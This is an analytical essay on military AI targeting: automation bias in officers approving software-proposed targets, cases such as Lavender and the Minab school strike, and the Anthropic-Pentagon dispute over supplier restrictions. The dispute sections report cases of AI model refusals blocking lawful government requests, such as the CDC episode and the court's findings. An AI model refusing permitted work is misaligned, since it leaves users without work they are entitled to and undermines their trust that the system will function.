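Guidelines for weapons do not help much in a headquarters where software proposes the targets and an officer approves each one. The Defence Ethics Committee left such decision-support systems out of its 2021 opinion. The officer's approval, which armed forces describe as the human decision, is a decision only if the officer would notice when the software is wrong. Accident investigators, psychologists and journalists have gathered a fair amount of evidence on how often people notice such errors.

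### The French opinion of 2025

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (January 2025) addresses decision support. Principle 7 limits each system to clearly defined uses for which the armed forces have tested and approved it, and requires them to repeat the checks as the system or its uses change. Principle 8 accepts that AI input may be useful or even necessary, but keeps human decisions subordinate to command's own assessment of the situation. Principle 9 allows officers at a low level to make decisions only if they report them to the level above.

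Guidelines 5 to 9 are mostly about the people who use the software. The ministry should study how soldiers work with it in real operating conditions, including when equipment is failing (5). Command should be able to raise or lower the level of automation (6). Soldiers must learn to recognise when an AI function has become degraded, compromised or insufficient (7), and must keep the skills to fight without it (8). The forces must define who is responsible for command, control and execution, whatever the software does (9).

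The committee knows about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It wants training to prevent over-reliance and gives commanders the right to decide differently from the software. It treats an officer's doubts as legitimate even when they rest on intuition, and expects the officer to check them "whenever possible".

The opinion closes the gap in scope by giving an army that lets software write its target lists French principles to follow. It is less clear that this will change much in practice, because the right to overrule the software is useful only to someone who doubts its output, and an analyst with automation bias does not. The committee also wants tools robust enough to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when a commander is overloaded, and wants command to be able to automate more tasks in high-intensity combat. This is reasonable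 for missile defence, but a commander too overloaded to think through a decision cannot question the software's solution either. The opinion sets no minimum time for a review, no limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour, and no test of whether officers catch mistakes.

Principle 7 is probably the most useful of these provisions because it doesn't depend on anyone being alert at the critical moment. If the army has never tested whether a program can identify military buildings, analysts are not allowed to use it for that, however confident they feel.

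### Patriot crews in 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

According to the British defence ministry's accident summary, the Patriot software classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery, and the battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and shot the aircraft down. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

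In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedures as largely automatic. They suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms, almost half the number of real missiles. A crew that had learned to trust the system would have had no reason to expect so many.

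A Patriot crew had to defend itself within a minute. An officer who approves targets from a list usually has more time and faces no immediate attack from the target. The Patriot accidents therefore show how training can weaken human approval, but not that approval must be weak in every setting.

### What experiments have found

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot.

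This result raises a concern about guideline 7, because a short course might turn soldiers' healthy suspicion of AI into misplaced confidence. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background, and perhaps in other ways, rather than teaching anyone about AI. The participants were also members of the public who had nothing to lose from a wrong answer.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments on simulated decisions to kill, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. The researchers first showed participants pictures of the damage drone strikes do to civilians, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a quick series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. One of the images reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether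 it showed enemies or civilians. After a robot classified the image, they could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

Although the robot's advice was random, participants reversed their decisions about 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online when it disagreed with them. According to the University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, after they heard the robot's advice.

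The task was deliberately hard. Participants relied on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second, and deferring to a confident adviser can be sensible when your own memory is that poor. An analyst with a file, a video feed and a colleague is in a better position, but has less chance of learning that the software is unreliable, because headquarters may need weeks to find out who was in a building it struck.

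None of these participants was a serving targeting officer. Military personnel did take part in experiments that the US Air Force ran in 2025, although the air force was mainly testing the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in one experiment, human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three plans of attack, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the software's plans were unworkable, for example because they called for the wrong sensor for the weather. The air force reported better results from a later round with American, British and Canadian personnel, in which 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' plans. This comparison somewhat favours the software, since it sets the best program against the typical human. Both experiments measured how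 good the plans were, not how often an officer under pressure would have spotted a bad one.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. By their account, staff received permission to use its lists widely after manually checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. Keating treats this as a case of humans serving as a "rubber stamp".

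Checking that a target was male was quick, but it could catch few of the errors that mattered. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name. Most of them would have been men, so an officer could have carried out the check perfectly on every target and still approved nearly all of the mistakes.

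The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine independently whether each target met the conditions of international law. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the six officers are anonymous and the military has not published its records. The two accounts conflict mainly over what Lavender did. The rules could have required an independent examination even if analysts had only 20 seconds to do it, and the military did not publish how long its analysts took or how many names they rejected.

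The Lavender case therefore provides detailed testimony, but not proof, that human approval became a formality. The 10 per cent error rate needs similar care because it comes from the sources' memory of an internal check, and its meaning depends on whom the military counted as a militant.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 within a month.

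Missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab on the first day, killing mostly children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Drawing on interviews with officials involved, it also described an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the officials as saying that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes further than this, because AI is only one of the four causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any of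 them. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, but here he is repeating Bloomberg.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the Iran school strike. By July it had not released the results. A separate intelligence review had been delayed, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them in late October, when David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US Central Command, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but a human had made the final decision.

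Petraeus is very likely right about the final decision, since nobody has suggested that Maven launched missiles by itself. But a human making the final decision is little evidence of control. If the school was on the list because of an old record, an officer who opened that record would have seen the same outdated information, and studying it longer would not have revealed the mistake. He would have needed a recent photograph. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the staffing cuts and the over-reliance on AI, both made it less likely that anyone would look for one.

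The American military has not officially accepted responsibility, but it has changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting process and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. According to Keating, Palantir also changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

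More AI could be a workable response to over-reliance on AI. Software can compare every building on a list of 1,000 with last week's satellite images, which a depleted staff can't. The value of the check depends on where its information comes from. A program that checked new images might have found the school, but one that rechecked the same database would probably have repeated the error and made everybody more confident in it.

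### The Chinese ship

The false report of nuclear weapons parts on a Chinese ship came from the same war. It circulated across the American military in the spring and almost led American forces to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), officials traced the mistake to an AI chatbot an analyst had used.

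Brittiney V (2026), in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, gives a fuller version of CNN's account, in which the analyst worked at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii and asked the chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. These details are less certain than the rest, because her newsletter campaigns against AI targeting and Keating, who read the same CNN story, did not think it showed exactly how the analyst had used AI. The whole story relies on anonymous sources. Central Command did not immediately comment, and the ship's real cargo is still unknown.

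If the detail about the second use of AI is correct, each officer who received the report could reasonably have assumed that somebody earlier in the chain had checked it. Officers trust a finished intelligence report more than an analyst's hunch because the format normally means that trained people have checked the contents. Software can now produce that format without the checking.

A common defence of human command, that an error has to get past many people, is weaker when those people rely on each other's checks. Suppose three officers review a false report, and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that it is false. If they check it independently, it gets past all three one time in eight. If the second and third officers rely on the first, it gets through half the time, although the file has three signatures in both cases.

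Someone caught this error after aircraft had taken off. This may have been partly because boarding a Chinese ship is rare and dangerous, so people senior enough to ask questions were paying attention. A building on a list of 1,000 targets gets much less attention.

### Minutes per decision

Two days before CNN's story, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted that human approval was enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None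 represented the armed forces, so the hearing is better evidence of critics' fears than of what happens in a targeting cell.

Calculating the average time available for each target shows when the fear is justified. That time, in minutes, is 60 times the number of reviewers on duty, divided by the number of targets that arrive in an hour.

Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. About 20 people did targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 war in Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If the same 20 people made all of those decisions, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

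The public figure of 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran averages about 42 an hour. The number of reviewers is not public, so the last two rows of the table assume a number.

| Case | Targets per hour | Reviewers on duty | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, by one officer's account | 180 | 1 | 20 seconds |
| 18th Airborne Corps' goal | 1,000 | 20 | 72 seconds |
| Iran, first day | 42 | 5 (assumed) | 7 minutes |
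| Iran, first day | 42 | 20 (assumed) | 29 minutes |

The rows for Iran may be too pessimistic, because forces usually prepare targets for the start of a war well in advance. If ten analysts had worked eight hours a day on the 1,000 targets for the previous 30 days, they would have had almost two and a half hours for each. Haste would then be a poor explanation for Minab. But checks that analysts complete weeks before an attack can be out of date by the time it happens. Over the rest of the month, when staff presumably had to find more targets as they went along, the average fell to about 17 targets an hour.

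The rows may also overstate the time available per target, because they are calculated as if reviewers were interchangeable. If every target needs a legal opinion and only two of the 20 people on duty are lawyers, each lawyer has less than three minutes per target on that first day, however long the other reviewers have.

When software proposes targets faster than people can review them, a commander has to let some wait or shorten the reviews. Suppose eight reviewers receive 60 proposals an hour, of which 5 per cent are wrong. A proper review takes 12 minutes and catches 80 per cent of the errors. The team can therefore review 40 proposals an hour, of which two are wrong, and it approves an average of 0.4 wrong ones. If the commander cuts reviews to eight minutes, the team can review all 60. Suppose these shorter reviews catch only 60 per cent of the errors. The team now reviews three wrong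 proposals an hour and approves an average of 1.2. The commander attacks about 50 per cent more targets and makes three times as many wrongful attacks. The figures are invented, but wrongful attacks will rise faster than total attacks whenever shorter reviews let the team review more proposals but catch a smaller share of the errors.

A shortage of staff also seems unlikely to explain such short checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names attributed to Lavender in about 206 hours. At 12 minutes each, the work would take 7,400 hours, or about a month for 31 analysts, which is a small commitment for an army at war. Analysts with the right skills may be scarce, and they would have to check again before each attack, but it seems more likely that the military did not think longer checks were worth the delay. One of Abraham's sources recalled constant pressure to supply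 more targets.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified at the September hearing, sees a similar pressure in Washington. He told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nine months after the first 1,000 targets, Iran was still attacking American forces. If more strikes don't make victory more likely, the case for giving reviewers less time is much weaker.

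### Humans make these mistakes too

On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family in Kabul. Analysts had watched his car for about eight hours and decided he was preparing a bomb attack. The air force inspector general who reviewed the strike blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The analysts had plenty of time, but they interpreted his actions, including loading water containers, as evidence for what they already believed.

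Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, makes the same point about the Chinese ship. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. She adds that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the information came from.

Defenders of AI targeting are right that the errors in Gaza and Minab are not enough to condemn it. Judging it requires comparing people who use the software with people who don't, on the same targets. Little evidence of this kind is public, and it goes out of date quickly. In early 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so humans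 may no longer be more accurate.

Better software also makes deference more sensible. Suppose an analyst judging whether a vehicle is military is right 70 per cent of the time and the software 95 per cent, that their errors are unrelated, and that she defers to the software in two out of three disagreements. She will then be right about 87 per cent of the time. But she would be right 95 per cent of the time if she always deferred, so requiring her approval makes the results worse. An army that cares only about accuracy would then have a reason to remove her. Keeping her would need some other justification, such as her responsibility for the decision or her ability to notice the kind of mistake nobody tested for.

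### More information, but about what?

Software can rush commanders, but it can also give them a fuller view of the situation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, calls for closer regulation of autonomous targeting but acknowledges that AI processes information on a scale no human team can match. The French committee hopes that AI will help soldiers tell combatants from civilians, for example by revealing that people are still living in a building.

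The best-documented example is discouraging. In October 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most surveillance was trained on his compound in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by Manson, describes how an early version of Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the humans had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

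If Barakat's account is true, the software worked as intended and detected a real vehicle, but it did not identify the people inside. By showing the commander something he could attack, it put the three men in more danger than if nobody had noticed them.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. His headline refers to an increase, but an increase would not show that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes in which Maven played a part is still secret and other things in the campaign may have changed too. His findings are stronger evidence against confident official claims that AI makes strikes more precise than they are for the opposite claim.

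What a commander learns depends on what he asks the software to look for. Staff could ask it to search for signs of civilians near each target as thoroughly as it searches for launchers. The number of warnings it raised and attacks officers then called off would be much better evidence that civilians were better protected than how quickly it produced the target list.

### Training and enforced delay

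The French committee relies heavily on training. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research, mostly on pilots and industrial operators, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Their review gives little reason to expect that simply warning soldiers not to trust the computer too much will work.

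Practice with failures seems to help more. In 2008 Manzey, Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid. Students who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, although still not completely. The sample was tiny, but the result is plausible and fits the experience of the Patriot crews, who had little practice at recognising false alarms.

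Armies could copy a method from airport security, where X-ray software occasionally inserts the image of a fake gun or bomb into a passenger's bag. This keeps staff alert and lets the airport record how many they miss. A headquarters could slip known errors into its target queue, with a block that stops any of them from reaching a weapon. If an officer approved nine out of ten false targets, command would know that his approval was a weak check. The error rate would also be a definite figure to report under principle 9. The number of proposals an officer rejects is a poorer measure, because a low number may only mean that the software is good.

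Evidence for enforced delay comes mainly from civilian life. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals healthier with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. They tested several ways of making people think first, such as having them give their own answer before seeing the AI's or making them wait for its advice. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explaining its recommendations did. People also liked them less, so a busy staff would be tempted to switch them off.

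Delay might have saved the Tornado, and it gave someone time to question the report on the Chinese ship. It did not help Ahmadi's family, because the analysts in Kabul spent those hours looking for confirmation. Delay is also impossible when a missile is seconds away. But most buildings on a target list will stay where they are, so an army could set a minimum review time for them. With 20 reviewers spending 12 minutes on each target, a headquarters could approve at most 100 targets an hour, a tenth of the 18th Airborne Corps' goal. Commanders who bought the software for its speed would lose much of that speed.

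## Suppliers who can restrict or switch off military AI

A military headquarters seldom makes its own software. The company that makes it can limit what the armed forces are able to do, even though its executives are outside the chain of command. In 2026, a dispute over this power between the American government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reached two federal courts. One ruled for Anthropic and the other for the government.

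### How a supplier can limit the use of force

If a headquarters uses a company's AI model to sort intelligence and draft target files, the company has several ways to restrict how the staff use it.

| Means | What the company does | Can it take effect during an operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Forbids certain uses | Not by itself, since the company would have to complain, sue or end the contract |
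| Model refusal | Trains the model to decline certain requests | Yes, if nobody has tried that request before |
| Update | Changes the model's behaviour in the next version | Only if the army installs the new version |
| Hosting | Runs the model on its own servers | Yes, within minutes |
| Withdrawal of service | Stops providing support and new versions | Slowly, if the army has its own copy |

A commander can plan around a restriction he knows about in advance, as he does with the range of a gun. If the contract rules out autonomous attacks, he can assign those attacks to another system or to people. A restriction the company imposes during an operation is more like a cancelled order, but the company has no authority over the troops and probably can't see what is happening to them.

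Model refusals complicate this distinction because the company may have decided on them long before the commander finds out. For command, when the commander finds out matters more. Testing can reveal refusals in advance, but rare ones are hard to find. If a model declines one lawful request in 1,000, testers who try 300 requests have about a 26 per cent chance of seeing a refusal, and they would need about 3,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance. A headquarters that makes 1,000 requests a day would average one refusal a day.

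In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones against the Russian fleet in Crimea, and they lost their connection to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage had never reached that far, that the Ukrainians had thought it did, and that Musk had refused their urgent request to extend it. In the corrected account, SpaceX did not cut off existing coverage, but the Ukrainians still discovered its limit during an attack. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut-off during a Ukrainian offensive in the Kherson region, also in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

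### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and later received special versions called Claude Gov. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the relationship, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". While those terms were in force, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work and gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

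In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also said AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a use could be lawful and still be dangerous.

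The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how Claude might identify a military target in war, determine that it meets the criteria for attack and launch the strike. A system that does all this is an autonomous weapon in the broad sense. If the contract term had the same scope, Anthropic was refusing to support weapons that the French Defence Ethics Committee would accept as partially autonomous.

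Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, whom the Trump administration calls the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

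Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he thought current technology could not safely handle some uses, and the company could not "in good conscience" agree to them. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

President Trump replied the next day that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated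 the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin wrote in her March injunction, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the government had never before applied this label to a domestic company.

### The evidence for an "operational veto"

The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and of questioning the use of its technology during an active operation.

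Michael later explained that by the approval role he meant a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it is worse for a commander than a fixed rule he can plan around, because he can't know in advance whether the company will agree. This is the best evidence for the government's complaint. If the company wanted to allow exceptions, it should have defined them in the contract and left the Pentagon to decide when they applied.

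The operation in question was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's reliability. A commander who hears that a supplier is asking about a secret raid may reasonably want to know what it will do next time, but asking questions is much less serious than disabling the software.

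The California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off Claude once the Pentagon or a contractor has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and outside cloud companies have tested it. Of the means in the table, Anthropic therefore has only contract terms, refusals trained into the model before deployment, changes in later versions and a gradual withdrawal of support.

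In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that the company had acted maliciously. The episode shows that restrictions meant for the public can obstruct a government user by accident.

### Two courts, two statutes

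On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 of title 10 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that the statute concerns covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. By then the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. Its lawyers also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

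Lin also found that the government had punished the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on 4 March, after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. None of this suggests that officials feared sabotage. However, Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and stressed that it is free to choose its suppliers.

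The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges straight to the appeals court. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function, so the majority did not need to find an adversary or a bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

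Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's response to the argument that Anthropic has no off-switch. The majority said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, which Anthropic will train. This is a good reply, because a supplier may be able to shape later models even if it can't alter the current one. But every AI company trains its models, so the reasoning could cover all of them. The majority could answer that the other companies had accepted "all lawful uses" and had less reason to block any. The government weakened that answer in California by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, in which case signing would not have removed the risk.

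Katsas also rejected the speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints an extract in which he observes that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and negotiations continued. The government acted only after the company rejected the contract term. The timing doesn't show which court is right about the government's motive, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. The government's earlier tolerance supports Katsas, while the complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum support Lin.

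Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the Act covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not an open restriction in a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

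The rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case. But Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

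### May a company refuse?

The government holds that no company may veto lawful military orders, a principle similar to the French one of liberty of action. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can remove a chief executive who decides which wars his company's software will support. Anthropic holds that a company may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. Anthropic knows better than its customers how its models fail, and the people who make a product still have consciences when they sell it to a government.

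Suppose an army asks a company for software that lets drones attack vehicles without an operator, and the company will sell only software that sorts images. The company has declined to supply a product, as a manufacturer might decline to make landmines, but it has not vetoed an order. The army can buy from someone else, build the software itself or use operators. The company's principle clearly outweighs the government's here. The government's principle becomes stronger if there is only one capable supplier, or if the army has built its procedures around the product and would need a year to replace it. Hegseth could not easily argue that the Pentagon was this dependent on one supplier, because he had told Amodei that it had many other vendors.

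Now suppose the company has signed the contract and hosts software that tracks incoming drones for a base. Forty drones approach at night, and the officer in charge switches the guns to automatic. An employee of the company decides that this is "lethal autonomous warfare" and cuts the connection. She may be right that it breaches the contract. But the government's principle prevails just as clearly here, because a breach is for lawyers to argue about afterwards and gives her no authority to decide whether the soldiers on the base are defended that night.

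The example also shows that a known restriction can cause a dispute during an operation if its wording is vague. The two sides should decide before signing whether automatic base defence is allowed and who interprets the term in an emergency. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI only months before its dispute with Anthropic, which exposed a conflict in the Pentagon's strategy.

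The company's principle still applies during combat. If the employee sees the software marking an airliner as a drone, she should warn the base at once. Command could also authorise her in advance to suspend the system for such a defect, just as it can give a private with a console the power to cancel an attack. She would then be using a power command gave her rather than overruling command. An unlawful operation falls outside the government's principle, which covers only lawful orders, although the government's lawyers usually decide what is lawful.

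Anthropic's refusal mostly resembles the image-sorting company's. Anthropic turned down a new contract term, and its existing restrictions had been in writing for two years. Amodei had also accepted that military decisions belong to the government. The two sides therefore disagreed less about who should command than about whether a company with these views would respect the government's command in a crisis. The Pentagon was entitled to doubt that Anthropic would, and to buy elsewhere. But that doubt does not justify trying to cut a company off from every military contractor, and a right to refuse gives little protection if using it can ruin the company. The government later described a narrower designation, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain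 Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

### The French answer: own the technology

France wants to avoid depending on a supplier's goodwill. Guideline 19 of the Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion asks the armed forces to take particular care to retain "national sovereignty" over the technology in a partially autonomous weapon's critical functions and software. This sovereignty covers design, production and maintenance, which makes sense because even a supplier that only maintains a system can let it deteriorate. On 1 May 2024 the defence ministry created AMIAD, a defence AI agency, to guarantee sovereign control over the technology.

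This control also depends on data. Guideline 3 of the French defence ministry's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) calls for the forces to train and test their models on data they control, suited as far as possible to military use and to the "desired level of sovereignty". If an enemy starts covering its rocket launchers with a new kind of netting, an army that holds the training images and the model can add new pictures and retrain the model without outside help. If it rents the model, it has to ask the company, and may have to hand over secret photographs.

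A small American component in France's SCALP cruise missile gave the United States a say over the missile's export. In 2018 Washington withheld approval for the component, which held up a sale to Egypt.

Sovereignty does not remove the supplier's power altogether, because a French company can also refuse. The government has more ways to deal with such a refusal, however, including the power to requisition goods and services for defence. The 2025 opinion gives less support to these refusals than Anthropic would. Its second principle is that companies are not "consumers of security" but must play an active part in national defence. This principle does not settle whether a company could meet that duty by selling image-sorting software while refusing to support autonomous attacks.

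The opinion admits that control over data will need investment and that France must accept the cost. The money is probably a smaller problem than the choice between performance and control. If the best model for a task is American, France must either use a weaker one or give up some control, and a model that recognises launchers less well also endangers civilians. France cannot be completely independent anyway. For AMIAD's classified supercomputer, the ministry chose the French company Orange together with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American firm. Nobody in the United States can switch the computer off, because it is in a French military building and has no internet connection, but an American government could block the supply of spare parts or a replacement.

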